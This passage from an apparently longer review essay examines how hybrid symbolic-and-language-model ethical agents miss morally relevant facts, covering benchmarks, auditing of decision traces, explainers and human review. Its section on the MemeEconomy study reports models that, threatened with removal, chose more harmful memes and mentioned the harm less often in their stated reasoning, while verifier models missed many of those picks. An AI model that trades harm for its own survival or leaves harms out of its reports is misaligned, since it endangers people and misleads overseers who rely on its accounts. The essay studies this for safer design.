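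In one clip, the person wearing the camera holds a shuttlecock out to a nearby badminton player. Qwen3-VL-8B proposed serving it across the net and justified this as a way to keep the rally going. It recognised the game but missed the handover, which determined what to do next.

A score of 0.385 doesn't mean that the model was right 38.5% of the time, because several actions can be reasonable in one scene and the annotations include only some of them. When Li and colleagues asked three people to propose one action each for 30 clips, their actions matched the annotations with an average score of 0.257. Every model scored higher than that on the full set when it only had to name an action. The scores are therefore better for comparing a model's strengths and weaknesses than for measuring its competence. They also concern practical norms, such as how to mow a lawn safely, so a high score may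 not mean that a model would detect a breach of confidence.

Li and colleagues used two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as reference points. They scored 0.553 and 0.472 respectively, but they worked from the annotators' instructions and had helped check the human annotations.

More capable models have since appeared and may notice more of what is morally relevant, but *MOREBENCH* scores had almost no correlation with results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. The smaller models in a family often scored higher than the largest, perhaps because they wrote out more of their reasoning. Results from fourteen 2025 models don't establish how well newer models would do, so a designer would need to test the particular model used in the agent.

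### Other words and other cultures

A model in the recognition step should report the same facts when only the wording changes. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Albrecht and colleagues, who reversed models' moral verdicts with simple rewording that kept the moral content. Those models are old, but Delphi also gave different verdicts on two descriptions of shooting the bear.

In a hybrid design, this instability carries over into the symbolic reasoner's decisions. For example, if the model flags a privacy concern for "she is having a bath" but not for "she is in the bathroom with the taps running", the same rules would keep the robot out in the first case and send it inside in the second.

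Snoswell and colleagues found 28 papers that tested whether moral judgments stay consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions, and they describe the findings as discouraging. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses a possible reason, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. A model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. Rewording familiar cases might reveal this even when the model's verdicts on the original versions are good.

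Some changes to a scenario should change the verdict, so a test has to separate the effect of context from the effect of wording. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) studies the effect of context on 22 models. It presents each scenario to each model 60 times, using three equivalent forms, both orders of the two possible actions, and ten repetitions of each combination. The newer models' extended reasoning was off in the main tests, and turning it on made only a marginal difference.

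An agent could use a shorter version of this method while it runs and ask a person whenever equivalent questions produce different labels. This would reveal unstable labels, but not a feature that the model misses however the question is worded.

There is much less evidence from different cultures. In the survey, 49 papers based their cases on an ethical or psychological framework, and almost all of these came from Western traditions. The exceptions included one paper that used ancient Sanskrit tales and another that drew on Chinese culture and norms. The people who set the standard in the newer tests also come mostly from a few countries. Of the 53 experts who worked on *MOREBENCH*, 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and most of the assessors in both experiments by Kilov and colleagues lived in the same three countries.

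The scores therefore mostly show whether models notice what people in a few English-speaking countries consider relevant. Some families, for example, would object to a male carer being alone with a female resident. They could add a rule about this to the reasoner, but it would never apply if the model did not report who was in the room. Editable rules are not enough to adapt an agent to another culture, because the model must also report the facts that the new rules depend on.

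### When the model has something to lose

The models in these tests had no goal that competed with reporting accurately. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave ten models such a goal. Each model acted as an investor that picked internet memes, posted them to online communities and earned points called karma. Some memes were harmful, for instance because they contained slurs or called for violence. In the prompt for the survival condition, the researchers raised the karma target to 50,000, warned the agent that it would be removed from the simulation if it fell short, and blamed it for a run of losses.

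One language model wrote a statement of its beliefs, desires and intention before choosing each meme. It was not a BDI agent in the usual sense, because no program selected plans from the beliefs.

All ten models picked harmful memes more often under survival pressure, by 14.8 percentage points on average. Under that pressure, every model except Gemma3-27B also mentioned harm or risk in its stated beliefs for a smaller share of its harmful picks.

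| Model | Harmful picks, normal | Harmful picks, survival | Harm or risk mentioned, normal | Harm or risk mentioned, survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 39.1% | 60.9% | 100% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 44.4% | 57.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.3% | 57.6% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 72.4% | 84.9% | 28.6% | 39.3% |

The evidence that models made more harmful picks is stronger than the evidence that they acknowledged the harm less often. GPT-5.1's acknowledgement rate fell from 100% to 42.9%, which would fit 9 out of 9 harmful picks and 6 out of 14, although larger counts could give the same percentages. The measure of acknowledgement is also crude. A program searches the stated beliefs for strings such as "dark", "risk" and "ban", even inside longer words, so "husband" counts as a mention of harm. Its results agreed only moderately with the majority verdict of three language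 models (kappa 0.49).

In further runs with three models, Sakib and colleagues varied each part of the prompt separately. Neither an instruction to maximise karma nor threatening language alone increased harmful choices. Adding the removal rule raised them from 29.6% to 38.8%, even when the rule was worded calmly.

The researchers also had the three models advise a client under the same pressure instead of investing for themselves. The share of harmful picks that came with an acknowledgement rose by 12.6 points on average, but harmful picks also rose, by 9.1 points. Removing the model's own stake seems to have made its reports more candid.

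Sakib and colleagues also showed models 92 of the memes outside the market and asked whether each was harmful. The models labeled 81 of them harmful (88%). Inside the market and under pressure, their responses acknowledged harm for only 49 of the same memes (53%). Pressure may explain part of this difference, but inside the market the models also had to bring up the harm without being asked about it.

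These results suggest a risk in designs where one model both pursues the task and reports the ethical facts. Suppose the prompt for the care agent's model says the care provider will replace the model if the father misses too many doses. The model might then leave out his objection to telling his daughter, and the solver would choose to tell her. Even a rule against disclosing information over his objection would not apply, because the solver would have no record that he objected.

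*MemeEconomy* does not show whether a separate model would report such facts more reliably, because no condition had a second model, unaware of the karma, label the memes for a symbolic reasoner. The closest test used three models as verifiers, which could block another agent's choice before it took effect. GPT-5.1 caught 33.3% of the harmful picks, and Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash each caught 50%. All the published figures for these verifiers are consistent with a test of 19 decisions, six of them harmful. The verifiers also read the acting agent's account of its choice, which may have influenced them.

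Sakib and colleagues then trained a small verifier, which made the right decision 97.5% of the time. However, its input included the meme's category, which the researchers had used to define the right decision. On two outside collections of memes, its accuracy was 76% and 59%.

A designer who uses a separate model for the recognition step could keep the task's targets out of its prompt, which would remove one incentive to omit a harm. The designer could also give it the original message or image instead of the acting model's summary, which may already leave something out. The model could still miss something that matters, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did in the untidy stories, where the omission brought no advantage.

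## What an audit can recover and what it misses

When a model overlooks a resident's privacy, an auditor's chance of discovering the mistake depends on what the design records and when a person can look at it. The six designs differ on both points:

| Design | What the model hands over | When | Who can check it | What decides | What a missed consideration leaves in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
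| Value-labelled choice | The values each action promotes or demotes | At run time | Experts can correct the definitions of the values beforehand, and users can read the labels afterwards | A weighted total | No entry for the value, or a zero |
| BDI agents | Beliefs, and in some designs plans | At run time | Programmers can check the list of intents beforehand, and users can read the beliefs and plans afterwards | Plan conditions, and value scores if the agent has them | No belief, or no plan to compare |
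| NeSy-LAD | A proposed action, a choice of rules, and database queries | At run time | Legal experts can check the rules beforehand, and engineers can rerun the queries afterwards | Prolog | A condition that counts as false |
| Principles2Plan | Ethical rules and their code | At design time | The user, before the planner runs | The lowest total cost | No rule and no penalty |
| GRACE | Proposed actions, and possibly the reasons found in a message | At run time | The Moral Advisor, after the agent acts | Ranked default rules, or the wrapped agent if the rules have no ranking | No grounded reason |
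| Delphi-Hybrid | Moral verdicts on a situation, its parts and its paraphrases | For each query | Anyone who reads the graph afterwards | A constraint solver and a majority vote | No node and no conflict |

Only Principles2Plan lets a person read all of the model's output before it affects a plan. With the other designs, people can approve the fixed parts in advance, such as the 25 traffic rules, but they see the model's interpretation of a particular situation only afterwards.

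An audit also requires the right records. NeSy-LAD stores the database queries that its models write. Wang and colleagues do this to make the system faster, but an engineer could also use a stored query to check whether the model requested the right information. In GRACE, the Moral Module can share its morally relevant observations and inferences as a justification, but *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* makes this optional. The paper adds that the Moral Advisor usually lacks full information about the situation and may observe different things from the agent. If the module missed a danger, an advisor who reads only its justification would probably miss it too, but might notice it in the patient's original message.

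### A valid derivation from incomplete facts

A critic can object that these designs have only moved the opaque judgment out of the decision and into the recognition step. To state the objection exactly, let F be the recorded facts, R the rules and priorities, and d the decision. A decision trace establishes that

F, R ⊢ d

which means that d follows from F and R. It does not establish that the facts in F are true, or that F contains every fact that matters.

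If the trace contains a false fact, the person it concerns can point to that line and object. They can't do this when a fact is missing, because the trace has no line for it. The resident whose robot locked the door after the detector missed a demotion could check every number in the trace and find all of them correct.

The hybrid designs mostly reason in ways that let a new fact overturn a conclusion. A stronger reason defeats a default rule, a newly detected demotion lowers an action's total, and negation as failure treats whatever is missing as false. A reasoner can therefore reach a decision that one more fact would have reversed, without making any logical error. Missing facts would do less damage if the reasoners used only ordinary deductive logic, where adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A missing fact could then prevent a reasoner from reaching a conclusion but could not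 make it reach a wrong one.

Consistency checks, such as belief revision in a BDI agent, also miss the gap, because a belief the agent never formed cannot conflict with anything.

Small rates of oversight add up. Suppose three features of a situation matter, and the model notices each of them independently with probability 0.9. The probability that it notices all three is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

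About 271 of 1,000 decisions would rest on an incomplete set of facts, yet all 1,000 traces would be logically valid. The model would have to detect each feature about 98.3% of the time to find all three in 95% of cases.

The figure of 27.1% incomplete records assumes that the model misses each feature independently. The share could be as low as 10% if the model always missed the three features together, or as high as 30% if it never missed more than one at a time. Some omissions do not change the decision, so the share of wrong decisions would be smaller than the share of incomplete records if the model made no other mistakes.

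A rate of 0.9 is well above that of the Madrid value detector, which found between 27.5% and 48.1% of the experts' labels, depending on the model. At 48.1% for each of three values, it would find all three in only 11% of cases. This comparison is harsh on the detector, because the experts often disagreed about the labels.

### How much judgment a term contains

How much judgment moves into the recognition step depends on the terms in the rules. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving taxi that must obey the speed limit. One line of code adds "speeding" to the facts if the taxi's speed equals or exceeds the limit. Anyone who can read that line can see that it counts a taxi driving at exactly the limit as speeding, which is probably a mistake.

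GRACE's rules for its therapist contain terms that no such line could settle. The table orders them from most factual to most evaluative.

| Term | What an auditor can compare it with | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi is speeding | The speed reading and the limit | Almost nothing |
| The patient asked for no intervention | The words of his message | What he meant by them |
| The park is sensitive data | His message and a list of sensitive kinds of data | Whether this place belongs on the list |
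| Harm is foreseeable | His message, which may not settle the matter | How likely the harm is, and whether that is likely enough |

In their appendix, Jahn and colleagues write that the assistant should report a risk of harm if it is "sufficiently foreseeable". The component that applies this term must estimate the danger and decide how much danger justifies a report. These judgments settle most of the moral question, and the rule "if harm is foreseeable, report it" adds only the last step. An auditor will see most of the ethical judgment in the case as a single line in the trace, F(h).

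Designers can move some of this judgment back into written rules. The taxi's program also uses constitutive norms, which derive new facts from existing ones. A therapist's program could have a constitutive norm that counts a stated plan of self-harm as foreseeable harm. The model would then only have to classify whether the patient stated such a plan. An auditor could check that answer against the patient's message, and clinicians could dispute the definition.

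But a definition misses whatever its writers did not think of, such as the patient who gives up his appointments and finds a new home for his dog. A designer could combine the two approaches, depending on how serious the consequences are. A stated plan would trigger a report to emergency services, while the model's broader judgment that something seems wrong would only make the assistant ask the patient about it or alert a clinician.

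### The skill of seeing what matters

Joris Graff's 2026 doctoral thesis at Utrecht University, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, gives a philosophical reason to expect omissions. Graff asks whether AI systems can be "functionally moral", meaning they respond to the morally salient features of a situation, whether or not they have moral reasons of their own. He argues that people cannot trust AI systems to do this across a wide range of situations, because the systems lack the uncodified skill to "see" morally relevant features.

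A skill is uncodified if nobody has set it out as rules. For example, a good nurse may notice that a patient goes quiet whenever his son enters the room, without following any rule about silence. If Graff is right, adding a symbolic reasoner does not solve the problem, because its rules apply only to features that something else has already detected.

Graff also argues that AI systems have no moral reasons, because they do not share the human "form of life", a term he takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. An auditor can leave that argument aside, because the claim about functional morality concerns how a system behaves. Test results can be evidence for or against that claim.

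The results support only part of Graff's claim. In the untidy stories that Kilov and colleagues used, three of the six models identified relevant features less well than people, but the other three showed no clear difference. A model with no ability to pick out moral features should have done much worse. However, Graff's conclusion is about trust across a wide range of situations, and 12 stories cannot establish that a model is reliable across such a range. Several models also did worse when the stories were less tidy, as he would expect.

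Testing an uncodified skill is difficult. *MOREBENCH* scored models against lists of considerations that experts had written, so a model gained nothing for noticing something the experts had overlooked. Such tests can show that a model misses what people commonly notice, but they are less suited to showing whether it can recognise something new. Stronger models have appeared since most of these tests were run, and their results could weaken Graff's case further.

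Graff accepts that functionally moral systems may be feasible in limited domains, and NeSy-LAD suggests a reason. It has four possible actions, 25 rules, and an ontology of 113 classes of things and 35 kinds of relation between them. In a domain of that size, people can list in advance what the program has to check for, so the model has less to detect by itself.

Even so, the designers need a separate way to detect situations that fall outside the domain. If the ontology has no class for a person waving for help at the roadside, for example, the car could apply all 25 rules correctly and drive past.

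Graff develops numeric default logic for limited domains, building on the same work by John Horty as GRACE. The logic assigns numbers to propositions and default rules, so several weak reasons can together outweigh a strong one. GRACE's ranking does not add reasons up. Graff also sketches how a program could learn the rules' numbers with the method used to train neural networks. An auditor could read the learned numbers, but a reason missing from the recognition step's output would still add nothing to the total.

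### What people can still test and dispute

Even if the judgment has only moved, people may find it easier to examine in its new place. When a symbolic reasoner makes the decision alone, it normally returns the same result for the same facts and rules, so after an incident an investigator can add the missing fact and run it again. If that corrects the decision, the omission caused the failure, and if it doesn't, the rules or priorities need attention too. In the bathroom example, the reasoner still sent the robot in after a privacy rule was added, which revealed a second fault, this one in the scale of penalties.

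The same experiment is harder to interpret with a single language model, because adding a fact to the prompt also changes the wording, and the investigator cannot be sure which of the two changed the answer. GRACE has a similar limitation when its rules do not resolve a conflict, because the wrapped agent then chooses and may choose differently if the case is repeated.

However, an investigator can rerun a decision only if they know what was missing. Wang and colleagues could trace many of NeSy-LAD's errors to faulty queries because their simulated scenarios came with correct answers. In a home, an investigation usually starts with a complaint, and a resident can't complain that the robot sent her son a picture if she never learns that it did.

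People can also dispute the rules and priorities without understanding the model. A patient can object to ranking his wishes below reporting harm, and if the advisor agrees, one change to the theory applies to every later conversation. But a right to challenge what is in the trace does not help someone who objects that it leaves something out. A contestable system should also let an affected person add a fact and receive a new decision.

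Jahn and colleagues suggest that GRACE could, in principle, let the wrapped agent challenge the Moral Module's theory and how the module applied it, with the advisor having the final say. The wrapped agent also reads the patient's message, so it could report a danger that the module missed. But under another option in the same paper, the Moral Module could hide morally salient features from the wrapped agent, which could not then point them out.

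A more general reply is that human institutions have the same weakness. A court applies written law to facts that fallible people have gathered, and its judgment can be legally faultless but unjust because a witness never came forward. Few people conclude from this that written judgments are useless. The objection therefore succeeds only if an agent's fact-finding is worse than the human alternative, or if its mistakes are harder to correct.

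A language model's oversights may be harder to correct than a person's. In many courts, each side has an interest in raising whatever the other left out, and the loser can often appeal. When a care robot acts within seconds, there is no opposing party to point out what its model missed. The model can also repeat the same oversight in every home that uses it, whereas a tired nurse's oversight affects her own patients. This repetition does give investigators more chances to find the fault, and they can then correct it everywhere at once.

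### Explaining the model's own judgment

An auditor could learn more if they could find out why a model reported one feature and left out another. Researchers have built tools called local post-hoc explainers for this purpose. These tools score how much each part of the input contributed to one output of a trained model. A common method is to remove words and measure how the output changes.

Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *The Quarrel of Local Post-hoc Explainers for Moral Values Classification*, compared such tools on language models trained to classify moral values in text. They combined each explainer's scores into an overall impact score for each term and measured how far the explainers agreed. Most explainers correlated only loosely with one another, and the researchers report "huge discrepancies". The scores also had no correlation with dictionaries in which people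 had listed the concepts they consider salient.

Because the explainers disagree, the explanation an audit produces can depend on which one the auditor uses. Suppose a model labels the sentence "She begged me not to tell her son" as a matter of loyalty. One explainer might attribute the label mainly to "begged" and another to "son", and an auditor who ran only one of them would not know that the explanation was uncertain. The mismatch with the dictionaries could mean that the models relied on words without obvious moral meaning, or that the explainers described the models wrongly.

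*From large language models to small logic programs* (Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, builds global explanations from explainers that disagree. A small logic program is easy to read, but an auditor would still need to measure how often it gives the same label as the model it describes.

Newer language models can write a justification, which is easier to read than a list of scores. In the Madrid detector, however, the model that writes the justifications does not choose the labels. The justification for "self-direction, strong support" may help a reader judge the "strong support" grade, but it cannot show how the detector chose self-direction.

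There is also evidence that a model's stated reasons can leave out something it is able to recognise. In Sakib and colleagues' simulated market, models under pressure acknowledged the harm of far fewer memes than they identified as harmful when the researchers asked them directly. The experiment does not reveal what caused the models' choices, but it does show that an auditor should not assume a model's stated beliefs include everything it could have reported.

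In the earlier *ValueDCG* study, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether four models understood values, separating knowing what a value is from knowing why it applies. Neither ability kept pace with the models' size. They suggest that models might write plausible explanations from the context without understanding the value involved. All four models are now old, so learning about current systems would require running the test again.

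Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, asks what a model would have to do for its explanation to count as giving a reason. He uses the philosopher Robert Brandom's account, on which someone who gives a reason takes on commitments. If one commitment proves incompatible with another, the speaker can lose the right to it and must repair or withdraw what they said.

Muhammad started with a short answer from Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He then pushed the conversation towards morally loaded words and told the model to assume an empirical finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it did not clearly withdraw what it had said. One answer from one model is very little evidence, and Muhammad concludes only that such explanations are tools for human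 reasoning and not yet clear contributions to it.

If someone deletes the belief that the father objects to a call, a symbolic reasoner drops any conclusion that depended on it the next time the program runs, but deleting a sentence from a model's written justification need not change the label beside it. Graff goes further and argues that explaining an AI system's outputs by the system's own reasons is misleading, because neither of the main philosophical accounts of motivating reasons allows people to attribute such reasons to it. A decision trace should at least mark a model's justification as generated text, so that nobody mistakes it for a step in the derivation.

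### Fixed lists and quoted evidence

Explanations cannot yet supply what is missing, so designers have to make omissions easier to notice. A fixed vocabulary helps because the program can record an answer for every item in it. If privacy was not found, the trace would contain the line "privacy: not found", which a resident could dispute like any other entry. The program could also rerun the reasoner with each absent item marked as present and list the items that would have changed the decision, so that a reviewer could check those first.

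The evidence for fixed vocabularies is encouraging but limited. Lilobot's model recognised all 14 intents in a very small test. In NeSy-LAD, Wang and colleagues used three methods for writing database queries, each giving the model more context and freedom than the last. They report that more freedom made the queries less likely to be semantically correct. Only two queries needed the freest method, for conditions that could not be resolved directly from the ontology.

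A fixed structure can help with rules as well as facts. Before translating the traffic rules into logic, Wang and colleagues wrote each one under five headings: where it applies, when it applies, whom it binds, what it requires, and what exceptions it has. A reviewer can see at once if a heading is empty, but the headings do not help the reviewer notice when one of several conditions under a heading is missing. The published formula for blocked lanes still lacks two conditions from the written rule.

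The evidence for simplifying the wording beforehand is weaker. Zin and colleagues write that models often produce "semantically incomplete" logic unless a person first simplifies or restructures the input, but simplification did not help in their own test.

Quoted evidence makes false labels easier to catch. If a model must quote the words behind each label, a program can check whether the quotation occurs in the text. The check has to allow for small differences. In the example that de la Cruz and colleagues print, the text has "fulfilment" and the quoted evidence has "fulfillment", so a search for the exact words would reject a genuine quotation.

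Quotations can also expose some omissions. A program could highlight every sentence in a message that no label quotes, including the one about finding someone to take the dog. Many highlighted sentences would be irrelevant, so a person would still have to read them. The method also fails if the important fact is missing from the text, for example because the camera did not show who was in the room.

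### Second readings and abstention

Another way to find omissions is to have a model read the situation more than once. If the model detects a feature with probability 0.9 on each reading, and its misses are independent between readings, it will detect that feature at least once in two readings 99% of the time. Two readings together would then identify all three features in 97.0% of cases, up from 72.9% with one. The second reading adds nothing if the model misses the same features both times.

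Running the same model again may not give independent readings. Gemma 3's scores barely moved when de la Cruz and colleagues changed its temperature and random seed, which they attribute to prompts that leave the model little room to vary. Such stable scores give no sign that more runs would find more labels, though they do not prove that the model missed the same labels each time.

Rewording the description should vary the model's reading more, but it does not help with a feature that the model misses in every version. Different models may have different blind spots. De la Cruz and colleagues ran five models on the same 7,600 texts but published only each model's separate scores. They could use the same data to count how many expert labels all five missed, which would show how much a combined detector could gain. A combined detector would also produce more false labels, since most of each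 model's labels did not match the experts'.

The second model can also act as a critic. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) describes a system where one model translates traffic regulations into a logic program and another judges whether the program is faithful to the text, looking for logical gaps. They repeat this until both the judge and the compiler accept the program. The judge can find a missing condition by comparing the program with the regulation, but this method is less suited to reading a situation, because no authoritative text lists everything that matters in a kitchen.

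The judge is also a model, so its approval can be wrong. In a small test by Sakib and colleagues, the verifiers missed at least half of the harmful choices, so designers would need to measure how many known omissions a judge detects before relying on it.

Abstention lets a model decline to choose a label when it is uncertain. This prevents harm only if the agent then does something safe, such as asking a question or calling a person. Lilobot's bypass would be unsafe in a care robot because it replies without the BDI program. Few studies have tested whether models recognise when they need more information. Abstention is also a weak defence against oversights, because a model that misses the open bathroom door will not abstain on account of it.

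### Where human review helps most

When Koumi and Kakas had a model translate policies, reviewers caught many errors by comparing the output with the original text. Principles2Plan lets its users make a similar comparison, but Zhong and colleagues have not tested how well users do this.

Finding what is missing from a situation is harder for people too. Even the experts behind *MOREBENCH* satisfied only about half of the weighted criteria when they wrote out their own reasoning. A reviewer who reads the model's list first may look only for the things it mentions. Reviewers would do better to read the original message or watch the video, and write down what matters, before opening the trace.

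Nobody can check every decision for missing facts, but a small random sample can reveal that a system has a problem. If 27.1% of decisions rest on incomplete facts, a sample of 20 has a 99.8% chance of including at least one such decision. Even a reviewer who recognises only half of the incomplete cases would have about a 95% chance of finding one. Careful reviewers with a sample of 200 could estimate the rate of omissions to within about six percentage points.

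Sampling requires designers to keep the original messages, images or recordings, since the trace contains only what the model reported. For a care robot, this conflicts with the privacy that the audit should protect. A recording of the bathroom might prove that the robot overlooked the resident, but storing it and showing it to a reviewer could violate her privacy again. The designers could ask for her consent, keep recordings only briefly, or test the recognition step with actors in a mock-up of the flat. Using actors would avoid recording her, but the test would include only the situations that someone had thought to stage.
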